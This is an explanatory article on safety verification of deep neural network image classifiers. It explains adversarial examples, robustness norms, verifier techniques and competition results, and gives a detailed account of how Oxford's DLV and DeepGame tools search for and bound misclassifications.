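# Safety verification of deep neural networks at Oxford: DLV, DeepGame and DeepConcolic

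## What does it mean to verify a neural network's decision, and which methods can do it?

DLV, DeepGame and DeepConcolic are tools for checking how a deep neural network behaves when its input changes slightly. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford developed them from 2016 onwards with Xiaowei Huang and others. DLV searches near an image for a change that alters the network's classification, DeepGame computes bounds on the size of the smallest such change, and DeepConcolic generates test inputs. The tools apply methods from formal verification, the field of proving programs and circuits correct, to systems that learned their behaviour from examples.

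### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. In a feed-forward network the numbers pass through successive layers of neurons in one direction only. A neuron with incoming values v₁, …, vₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b (the bias) computes

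u = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

and then applies a simple function to u. The most popular choice is ReLU, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The three neurons in its first hidden layer compute 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁. For the input (0, 1), these sums are 1, −2 and 1, so after ReLU the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. The first neuron of the next layer has weights 2, −7 and 1, so it computes 3. Real image networks do the same kind of arithmetic with up to millions of weights, which are set by training rather than chosen individually by people.

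Such networks can be very accurate and still have adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from a correctly classified one but that the network classifies differently. *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) shows several based on dashboard-camera photographs. Changing one pixel made a network classify a green traffic light as red with 56% confidence, and in another photograph a red light was classified as green with 90% confidence. Kwiatkowska concedes that the case is somewhat artificial, since a car's controller would also use other sensors.

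### How large is a small change?

To measure what "slightly" means, researchers mostly use four norms. If an image has four entries and they change by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0, the L0 norm of the change is 2, the number of entries that changed. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, 0.4.

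The choice of norm matters. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. Changing every entry by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, makes no visible difference. That change has an L∞ norm of only about 0.004, but an L0 norm of 3,072. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has an L0 norm of 1 and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. A guarantee for small changes under one norm may therefore provide little assurance about changes that are small under another.

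One more quantity connects changes in the input to changes in the output. A network has Lipschitz constant K, for a given norm, if none of its scores ever changes by more than K times the size of the input change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

Knowing K immediately gives a guarantee. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 0.6 and K = 2. A change of size d lowers the winning score by at most 2d and raises any other by at most 2d, so the lead shrinks by at most 4d and stays positive as long as d is below 0.15. But K has to be large enough for the steepest point anywhere in the input space, which usually makes the guaranteed distance much smaller than the true one.

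### Robustness in place of a specification

Verification normally starts from a specification. One is easy to write for a sorting routine, whose output must contain the same entries as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a picture shows a traffic light, and if one existed, there would be little need for the network.

Some networks do have ordinary specifications. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which correspond to the states of the aircraft, and engineers have written ten properties for the family (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each of these inputs has a meaning by itself, unlike a pixel in an image.

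For images, then, researchers fall back on something weaker. Whatever a traffic light is, an imperceptibly altered photograph of one still shows one, so the network's answer should not change. The formal version is pointwise robustness. Given an input x and a region η around it, the network is robust at x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ in η

where the region is usually the set of all inputs within some distance r of x. The maximum safe radius asks how large r can become. It is the distance to the nearest input with a different label:

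MSR(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : label(x′) ≠ label(x) }

The network is robust within distance r exactly when r is smaller than MSR(x).

Local robustness does not imply correctness, because a network that calls a cat a dog, and does so for every similar picture, is still robust at that input. The person who picks the region also assumes that everything in it deserves the same label, which is false if r is too large. Every image lies within L∞ distance 0.5 of a uniform grey one, so no useful classifier can be robust at that radius for all its inputs. The definition also covers only one input at a time. Kwiatkowska writes that researchers usually estimate global robustness by averaging local robustness over a test set. This average does not guarantee robustness at a new input.

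### What a counterexample, a proof and a test suite establish

Suppose a search finds a misclassified image at distance 0.8 from x. This counterexample gives an upper bound of 0.8 on the maximum safe radius, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the image. If a verifier also proves that the label is constant within distance 0.3, then 0.3 is a lower bound. DeepGame computes both bounds and narrows the gap between them.

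Many methods only search for a small change to the input that alters the network's decision. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, for instance, computes how to change each pixel to increase the classification error most, and takes a step in that direction. If it finds no such change, the decision is still unverified, because a different search might have found one.

A test suite in which every test passes does not prove that a decision is safe either. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10³⁷⁴ variants in which each pixel changes by at most one grey level, and a suite can sample only a tiny fraction of them. A failed test close to a correctly classified image is an adversarial example and gives an upper bound on the safe radius, but passed tests give neither an upper nor a lower bound. Huang and colleagues still consider testing useful because it works on networks too large for proofs and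 can support an assurance case, the kind of documented argument that regulators of safety-critical systems already accept.

A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe region as safe, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returns "unknown" for every query is sound. Achieving both is hard because verifying a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, and every known complete method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

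### How verifiers work

The most direct approach is constraint solving. The verifier writes one equation for each neuron's weighted sum, u, and one either-or condition for each ReLU (either u is positive and the neuron outputs u, or u is negative and it outputs zero). It adds the limits of the region and the condition that some wrong class scores highest, then passes all of this to a solver. A solution is an adversarial example, and if no solution exists, the region is safe. The either-or conditions make the problem hard to solve, because 300 of them allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU conditions directly and split them into cases only when necessary. According to Kwiatkowska, it can handle networks with up to 300 ReLU neurons, the size of one ACAS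 Xu network. Even at that size, Kaulen and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. DLV also uses a constraint solver, but applies it layer by layer.

Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, processes the whole region at once by computing, at each layer, a simple shape that is certain to contain every possible value. Intervals are the simplest shape. In the toy network above, take all inputs within L∞ distance 0.1 of (0, 1), which leaves x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.9 and 1. The three hidden neurons then output values in [0.9, 1.4], exactly 0, and [0.8, 1]. The next neuron, which doubles the first value and adds the third, must lie in [2.6, 3.8]. The region is safe if the lower bound on the right class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. The method is sound and fast,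 but the shapes also include values the network cannot produce, and this excess grows from layer to layer. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a road-sign classifier whose score for "stop" lies in [1, 3] and for "yield" in [2, 4]. The overlap may be real or may come from the oversized shapes, so the verifier can only return "unknown". Tools therefore often use tighter shapes such as zonotopes, which can represent dependencies between neurons.

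Linear bound propagation reduces the same looseness by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. In the toy example the neuron computes 2(4x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁), which is 7x₁ + 3x₂, and its true range is [2.7, 3.7]. Interval arithmetic gave a wider range because it treated the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. The linear method has to approximate only where the sign of a neuron's sum is undecided. If the sum u can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the verifier replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, 0.75(u + 1) above it and a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 below it. It can then tune the lower line's slope by gradient ascent to get the tightest final bound. The computation consists of large matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly.

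When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem, either by cutting the input region in two or by treating an undecided neuron's positive and negative cases separately. Each half has tighter bounds than the whole. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every piece safe or found a counterexample. For ReLU networks, combining bounds with splitting can be complete, though each round of splitting may double the number of pieces.

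### What the best verifiers settle today

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared these tools on common problems and equal-cost hardware. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and none if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 for each wrong answer. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT placed first, second and third on the main track. Kaulen and colleagues noted that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

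Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again among 13 tools. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The newcomer Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, came third, and NeuralSAT, which combines bound computations with the case-splitting logic of constraint solvers, came fourth. None of the Oxford tools took part in either year.

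The overall figure of 94% hides large differences between kinds of network:

| Benchmark | Networks | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, 300 neurons | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional, 138 million weights | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |
| TinyImageNet | residual, 3.6 million weights | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
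| Traffic signs | binarised, 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Certified training | convolutional, seven layers | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| Vision transformers | two or three layers, about 70,000 weights | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

Verification has come far since Reluplex. Three tools now settle all 186 ACAS Xu problems, most of them within seconds. A network's size alone does not predict how hard it is to verify. The winner easily handled the largest network in the table, partly because some of its problems let only a single pixel vary, while every leading tool failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with a two-thousandth as many weights. Transformers contain operations that straight lines approximate poorly. The two in the benchmark are also far from those used in practice. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to give verifiers a chance, and they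 classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are all either +1 or −1, the tools succeeded only in finding counterexamples and never proved a region safe.

These percentages don't measure the share of everyday images that a verifier can handle, because the designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks removed images that simple bound propagation can already prove safe. The time limit was also around 100 seconds per problem. The certified-training benchmark was deliberately made harder still by over-representing problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle with 1,000 seconds per image. Those failures were only 5% of 60,000 problems, as the benchmark's six networks had been trained in a way that makes proofs easier. Such training also lowers accuracy. One of the networks classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs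 correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness at an L∞ radius of 2/255 for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255, the figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%.

The competition also shows that software can give wrong answers even when the method behind it is provably sound. The theory uses exact real numbers, but computers round. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. A false "safe" verdict loses points only if another tool produces a counterexample, so the table omits one result. ACT reported all 200 transformer problems safe, while no other tool reported more than 123. Kaulen and colleagues had already warned that this benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because its designers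 filtered out nearly all the images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which makes its perfect score somewhat suspect.

### The Oxford programme

Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu released DLV as a preprint in 2016, when verifiers for networks of realistic size hardly existed. They presented it in 2017 at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification, where Reluplex also appeared. Most of the other work followed within about a year. In 2018, Matthew Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska published a feature-guided search for adversarial examples, which found the traffic-light pictures within seconds. DeepGame grew out of that search. Wu, Wicker, Wenjie Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska released it as a preprint in 2018, and the journal version followed in 2020.

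Youcheng Sun was the first author of DeepConcolic, also from 2018, and Daniel Kroening, then also at Oxford, joined Wu, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska. Huang moved to the University of Liverpool, his affiliation in the survey he wrote with Kroening, while Ruan went to Lancaster and Sun to Belfast, so the later work on these tools spans several universities. Kwiatkowska's 2019 paper lists the European Research Council and a mobile autonomy grant from the British research council EPSRC as funding for her part of the programme.

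That paper, an invited contribution to the concurrency-theory conference CONCUR, also announced a change of direction, towards verifying Bayesian neural networks. DLV and DeepGame each check one trained network with fixed weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, which represents the uncertainty that remains after training. Verifying it means finding the probability, under that distribution, that the classification stays the same throughout the region. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly for networks of interest, so the group proposed to sample from it. Each sample is an ordinary network with fixed weights, which an existing verifier such as DLV or Reluplex can check, and the share of robust samples estimates the probability.

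The guarantee is now statistical and requires many verification runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Kwiatkowska also notes that researchers have observed a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in deep networks. She reports that robustness increases with training in Gaussian processes, a different probabilistic model for which her group developed formal guarantees, but she does not explain the difference.

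## How does DLV search a region for misclassifications, and what does a "safe" verdict cover?

DLV searches the region around a given input for a misclassified point and reports the region safe if it finds none. Because it checks only finitely many points, the verdict holds for the whole region only if no misclassified points lie between them. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues worked out conditions that guarantee this, then relaxed most of them so that the tool could run on real image classifiers.

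### The search, layer by layer

The user gives DLV a network, an input x and a starting layer, which can be the input layer or a hidden one. In that layer, DLV selects a limited number of dimensions, those whose values lie furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues expect changes to these values to alter the class most readily. The user also sets a step size and a number of steps. The region is a box in which each selected value can move that many steps up or down, while all other values in the layer stay fixed.

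A manipulation moves one or more of the selected values by one step each. Applying manipulations one after another produces a chain of points, which Huang and colleagues call a ladder. A ladder starts at x and ends where the next step would leave the region. Together, the ladders form a tree in which every point has one branch for each permitted manipulation.

DLV then checks whether the class changes anywhere along a ladder. To classify a point in a hidden layer, it first maps the point back to an image. For ReLU layers, the constraint solver Z3 looks for values in the preceding layer that would produce the point, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. DLV can directly invert sigmoid layers, which use a smooth S-shaped function. If Z3 finds no suitable values, no permitted image leads to the point and DLV discards it, so any counterexample is an actual image.

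If DLV finds a class change, it stops and reports the image. Otherwise it reports the layer safe and moves on to the next, until it reaches the output. For each selected neuron it picks a neuron in the next layer that depends on it, again preferring extreme values. Two conditions connect the layers:

- The new region, mapped back, must cover the old one. DLV enlarges the new box until Z3 confirms this.
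- Each manipulation in the old layer must correspond to a chain of manipulations in the new one. DLV adjusts the step sizes and the length of the chain until Z3 confirms this too.

Under these conditions, a safe verdict in the deeper layer implies a safe verdict in the layer before it.

### Two meanings of "safe"

General safety is pointwise robustness applied to a layer, meaning that every point in the region has the same class as x. Safety with respect to manipulations is weaker. It means that the class never changes along any ladder, provided that the tree includes every permitted branch and the boxes between successive points cover the whole region.

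General safety implies safety with respect to any set of manipulations (Theorem 1), because every point on a ladder lies in the region. Verification needs the opposite direction, which Theorem 2 provides. If the manipulations are minimal and no ladder contains a class change, the whole region is safe.

A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two finer ones that meet at a point whose class differs from the classes at both ends. Suppose a step starts and ends at images classified as 7 but passes through one classified as 9. Comparing the ends would miss the 9, so the step is too coarse. With minimal manipulations, checking the two ends is enough.

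Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and that even checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network. They instead refine the manipulations from layer to layer, which makes DLV less likely to miss a class change but does not establish the condition that Theorem 2 requires.

### A missed class change in two dimensions

The paper's smallest example shows the problem. A network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each learned from 5,000 points to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. Its accuracy is over 99%. For the input (3.59, 1.11), DLV starts in the input layer with a step size of 1 and one step in each direction, so the region is

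[2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]

Each coordinate can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives eight manipulations, excluding the case where neither moves. They lead to the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its four sides. The network puts all eight points in the same class as the centre, so DLV reports the input layer safe with respect to these manipulations. But the square also contains points of the other class, which lie between the nine points DLV checked.

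DLV then moves to the first hidden layer, where it selects neurons 17 and 19 and allows their values to change by up to 3.6 and 3.52, respectively. The new manipulations map back to different points in the plane, and the network assigns one of these points to the other class. DLV's final verdict is therefore "unsafe", which is correct.

The deeper layer corrected the error here, but this is not guaranteed without minimal manipulations. If DLV had also missed the change at every later layer, it would have returned the same "safe" verdict that it gives for a region that really is safe.

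### What a full search costs, and how DLV avoids it

With m selected dimensions, each point has 3^m − 1 manipulations. That is 8 for m = 2, but about 4 × 10⁷¹ for the 150 dimensions used on handwritten digits. At a billion checks per second, a single step of the full search would take around 10⁵⁵ years. DLV avoids this with four shortcuts, each of which weakens the verdict.

If DLV selects 150 of a layer's 21,632 neurons to vary, its verdict covers only changes to those 150 while the others stay fixed. An ordinary small change to an image usually alters many more neurons. If the search starts in a hidden layer, the region limits neuron values rather than pixel values, so a safe verdict does not directly give a safe radius around the image.

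DLV also divides the selected dimensions into features, which it assumes to be independent. In the image experiments, each feature had five dimensions and so 3⁵ − 1 = 242 manipulations. The 150 dimensions formed 30 features, which reduced the total to 7,260 manipulations. Huang and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that natural images combine features that each vary in only a few ways, but they do not prove that the features are independent in any particular network. Searching each feature separately can miss a misclassification that occurs only when a neuron in one feature rises and a neuron in another falls.

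The third shortcut loosens the link between layers. When a chain in the new layer had to reproduce an old manipulation exactly, the steps became tiny and the search took too much computation. DLV therefore accepts a chain if the target lies in the box between two successive points that are at most ε apart. The theorem that carries a safe verdict back to the previous layer assumes exact refinement, so it no longer strictly applies. In the image experiments, ε was 1.0, as large as the initial step.

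DLV can search along a single path, changing features in a fixed order with the most prominent first. This often finds a counterexample quickly but leaves most combinations untried. A multi-path search instead uses Monte Carlo tree search to try many orders, and may find a counterexample closer to the original input. It is guaranteed to converge only with infinitely many samples. If either search ends without a counterexample, DLV may have missed one.

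### Experiments on image classifiers

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They used a step size of 1.0 and one step in each direction for all four image networks. Huang (2017) gives the size of the traffic-sign network in *Verification of Deep Learning Systems*.

| Images | Parameters in the network | Starting layer | Dimensions selected | Time to find a counterexample |
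|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 600,810 | first hidden | 150 of 21,632 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1,250,858 | first hidden | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 571,723 | first hidden | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (large photographs, VGG16 network) | 138,357,544 | second | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | not reported |

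On MNIST, DLV could change the class of most of the images by altering at most 100 dimensions, and of some by altering at most 30. With a limit of 40, it reached the output layer for some images and reported every layer safe. These are the paper's clearest safe verdicts for real images, but they can't come from a full search, because 40 dimensions allow about 10¹⁹ manipulations. Grouping the dimensions into features of five leaves only 1,936 to check, so the verdicts depend on the independence assumption.

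DLV's verdict can change with the size of the region, as a CIFAR-10 example shows. Huang and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 25 to 145 for one photograph of a car. DLV reported "safe" at every setting before the last, where the network classified the image as a truck. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 500 dimensions, people could see the changes but still recognise the right class.

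In the traffic-sign tests, the network recognised a stop sign with full confidence. After about 20 minutes, the multi-path search found an altered version that the network classified as a 30-mile speed limit with confidence 0.79. Within seconds, it found an altered 80-mile limit sign that the network classified as a 30-mile limit with confidence 0.99.

DLV's reputation for scaling comes from its tests on VGG16. Huang and colleagues show two photographs of street signs. For one, DLV changed 6,346 dimensions, 0.2% of the layer, and the network classified the result as a bird house. In the text, they write that DLV reported the other image safe for 20,000 dimensions, but in the caption they write only that it could not find an adversarial example. The caption is more accurate, because a full search would involve about 10⁹⁵⁴² manipulations at each point, and the selected dimensions make up only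 0.6% of the layer.

### DLV compared with attacks

Because DLV produces counterexamples, Huang and colleagues could compare it with two methods that only search for them. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes each pixel by a step of size ε. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) computes how strongly each pixel pushes the network towards a chosen wrong class, then changes the most influential pixels. In this test, DLV searched a single path in the first hidden layer. The table gives the results for 500 random MNIST images, with distances averaged over the successful attempts.

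| Method | Setting | Success rate | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

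The parameter θ limits how much JSMA may change a pixel. The distances must be averages over the pixels, because the ordinary L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its L2 norm. They can therefore be compared with each other but not with unaveraged distances.

JSMA was the best attack. It had the highest success rate, and when its success rate was similar to DLV's, it made much smaller changes. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes but tried all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues regard the two as similar in speed. FGSM was the fastest.

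The comparison also shows that DLV's failure to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that no close one exists. With 75 dimensions, DLV failed on 47.7% of the images, while JSMA at its better setting failed on only 1%. So at least 46% of the images had an adversarial example, but DLV did not find one. This is consistent with DLV's definition of safety, because JSMA could make changes that lay outside DLV's region.

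In a separate test on an image of a 7, DLV searched many paths in the input layer and found an image classified as 3 at an L2 distance of 0.14, closer than JSMA's 0.17. If every altered pixel changed by the full range, these distances would correspond to about 15 and 23 pixels. The comparison covers only one image, and Huang and colleagues note that this kind of search may take longer.

### Does DLV scale better than Reluplex?

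Huang and colleagues claim that DLV scales much better than early methods that encoded a whole network as constraints. Reluplex also encodes the whole network, and it had handled 300 ReLU neurons. Huang and colleagues doubt it could handle their MNIST network, which has 630,016 by their count. DLV did run on much larger networks than Reluplex had, and it supports sigmoid neurons, which Reluplex does not.

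But the tools check different things. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five input points, using five L∞ distances for each. At one point, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds (about four hours) to prove that no adversarial example exists within distance 0.1. That proof covers every combination of real values that the network's five input variables can take within that distance, whereas DLV's verdict on the street sign covers only a selection of points, in which 99.4% of the layer's values stay fixed.

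DLV appears to scale better than Reluplex mostly because it checks points one by one. Running a large network on one more point takes little computation, so the network's size hardly limits DLV. The number of dimensions that may change does limit it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially as features are added, which puts full verification of larger images out of reach. The small two-dimensional network has 60 hidden neurons, well within Reluplex's range, and a search without gaps would have found the class change that DLV missed in the input layer. DLV therefore scales better at finding counterexamples, but the experiments do not show that it scales better at proving that none exist.

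Reluplex's guarantee has limits too. Katz and colleagues list better protection against floating-point errors as future work. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that verifiers claimed to be sound and complete may rely on solvers whose heuristics break soundness. Such errors come from the implementation, whereas DLV can miss a class change even with exact arithmetic.

### The dispute over discretisation

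Katz and colleagues objected in 2017 that a "safe" verdict from DLV holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. They wrote that their own method can rule out irregularities between the points. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, also described DLV as partly based on discretisation, and added that it checks only robustness, not general properties.

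Later surveys disagree about whether DLV is sound and complete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls the original DLV complete, but sound only if the search tree is minimal. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls it both sound and complete, but only for the region and manipulations considered, and assuming that images are discrete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says that completeness is not guaranteed and that soundness is hard to achieve, because a coarse discretisation can miss violations.

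The disagreement is partly about terminology. Huang and colleagues call their method sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. They are describing a search for adversarial examples, which is complete if it finds every one that exists. For a verifier, missing an adversarial example means calling an unsafe region safe, which is a failure of soundness. Liu and colleagues therefore say the method is sound only if the manipulations are minimal. DLV as implemented does not establish minimality, so it is not sound by the verifier's definition. It always gives a definite answer, but that is of little use by itself, because a program that answered "safe" to every query would do the same.

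Liu and colleagues also wrote a simplified version of DLV that reports a property holds only if interval bounds on the outputs prove it. It still searches the hidden layers for counterexamples, but no longer treats finding none as proof. These changes make the method sound but incomplete, as interval methods generally are.

The best argument for discretisation is that digital images are discrete. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If DLV changed pixels one level at a time and tried every combination, it would test every storable image in the region, and finding no misclassification would prove the network safe on all of them. Huang and colleagues add that the benefit of treating the space as continuous is "not yet clear".

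This argument is sound, but it does not apply to the experiments. In the input-layer comparison with JSMA, DLV changed MNIST pixels by 1.0, the full range, which skips the 254 levels between black and white. The other image experiments searched hidden layers, where each neuron combines several pixels using real-valued weights, so the possible values do not form a grid with steps of 1.0. Huang and colleagues call searching in unit steps impractical. In their 2018 survey, they describe another remedy, taken from the group's later work, which uses a Lipschitz constant for the network to determine how fine the steps must be to avoid missing a misclassification between them.

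## How does DeepGame bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example?

DeepGame finds a lower bound on the maximum safe radius by checking that none of the images on a grid within that distance are misclassified. It then uses a Lipschitz constant for the network to account for the images between the grid points, a step that DLV lacked.

### Feature-guided testing

The grid and the game come from an earlier tool, SafeCV. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska designed it to find adversarial examples without access to the network's weights or architecture (*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). It relies on SIFT, a standard computer-vision algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image, called keypoints, such as spots darker or lighter than their surroundings. SIFT gives each keypoint a position, a size and a response strength. SafeCV turns the keypoints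 into a probability distribution over pixels, with most of the probability near strong keypoints.

SafeCV searches for adversarial examples through a two-player game. One player picks a keypoint, and the other picks a nearby pixel and sets it to its highest or lowest value. They continue until the class changes or the image leaves the permitted region. SafeCV plays many games and increasingly favours the moves that led to close adversarial examples.

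With one minute per image, SafeCV changed an average of 14.1 values per image across 1,000 MNIST digits. The optimisation-based attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW) needed 8.5, and two variants of JSMA needed 17 and 20. On CIFAR-10, SafeCV changed an average of 9 colour values, and the JSMA variants changed 25 and 20. CW changed an average of 5.8 pixels, which could mean anything from 5.8 to 17.4 colour values, so it is unclear whether it changed fewer values than SafeCV.

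Wicker and colleagues also gave conditions under which a failed search would prove that no adversarial example exists. They placed a ball of radius τ/2 around each grid image, where τ is the grid spacing, and argued that these balls cover the region. This is false under the L1 norm they used, because even in two dimensions the centre of a grid square is at distance τ from all four corners, so no ball reaches it. DeepGame instead uses a radius that grows with the number of dimensions.

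### A grid without gaps

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a class's score can change as the image changes, so the winning class's lead at one image gives a distance within which the classification cannot change. For example, if the lead is at least 0.9, and the constants of the winning score and any rival score add up to at most 2, no image closer than 0.45 is classified differently. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) apply this argument at every point of a grid and make the grid fine enough that the safe balls around its points cover the region.

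The grid consists of all images in the region that differ from the original image x by a whole multiple of τ in each dimension. The images farthest from it lie at the centres of its cells, half a cell's width from the nearest grid image. For n dimensions, the width d(k, τ) depends on the norm k:

d(1, τ) = nτ, d(2, τ) = √n · τ, d(∞, τ) = τ

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so under L2 the width is 28τ and the centre of a cell is 14τ from the grid. Balls of radius 0.45 cover everything if 14τ ≤ 0.45, which limits τ to 0.032, or about eight grey levels. The general condition is

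d(k, τ) ≤ 2 · lead(g) / (K_w + K_c)

for every grid image g and every rival class c. Here lead(g) is the winning class's lead over the runner-up at g, and K_w and K_c are the Lipschitz constants of the winning and rival scores.

Under this condition, any misclassified image has a misclassified grid image within ½d(k, τ). Let FMSR, the finite maximum safe radius, be the distance from x to the nearest misclassified grid image. Then

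FMSR − ½d(k, τ) ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR

The upper limit holds because a misclassified grid image is itself an adversarial example. The lower limit holds because the nearest adversarial example can be at most half a cell's width closer than the nearest one on the grid. In the MNIST example, the error is at most 0.45.

The condition is strict because the lead has to be large at every grid image, not just at x. Scores change continuously, so the lead is zero wherever the class changes. In the example, some grid image lies within 0.45 of any such point, so its lead is at most 2 × 0.45 = 0.9. Apart from the limiting case of exactly 0.9, the condition therefore fails in any region that a class boundary crosses, and holds only if the whole region is safe. This leaves the two-sided error bound unproven for regions that contain an adversarial example, where it would be most informative. A user can still get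 a valid lower bound by applying the condition to a smaller region that stops short of the boundary.

### The game

With τ = 0.032, each pixel can take about 32 values, so the grid over all MNIST images has about 10¹¹⁸⁰ points. DeepGame divides the image into features and explores the grid through a game similar to SafeCV's. The feature player picks a feature, and the pixel player then changes a dimension inside it by τ.

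If the players cooperate, both try to reach a misclassified image as close to x as possible. The distance they reach with best play is FMSR, so solving the game gives the maximum safe radius to within the grid error.

In the competitive version, the feature player tries to maximize the distance while the pixel player still tries to minimize it. The result, called feature robustness, measures how far the image has to move when the changes are made to its most robust features. It can't be smaller than the cooperative value. A high feature robustness doesn't mean that the image is safe, since an attacker can use the weakest feature.

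DeepGame uses three search algorithms to bound these values:

- **Monte Carlo tree search** gives upper bounds for both games. It plays random games from promising positions and uses their results to decide where to look next. In the cooperative game, any misclassified image it reaches gives an upper bound. In the competitive game, the bound has to hold for every feature, so DeepGame takes the largest of the bounds for the individual features.
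- **Admissible A\*** gives lower bounds for the cooperative game. For each image it has reached, it adds the distance from x to an estimate of the distance still to go, then continues from the image with the lowest total. "Admissible" means that the estimate is never too high. The lowest total therefore cannot exceed FMSR, and it rises as the search proceeds.
- **Alpha-Beta Pruning** gives lower bounds for the competitive game. This algorithm, familiar from chess programs, skips moves that cannot affect the result. If one feature guarantees a distance of 2 and the search finds an adversarial example at 1.5 in another, it can drop the second feature, because the feature player would never choose it.

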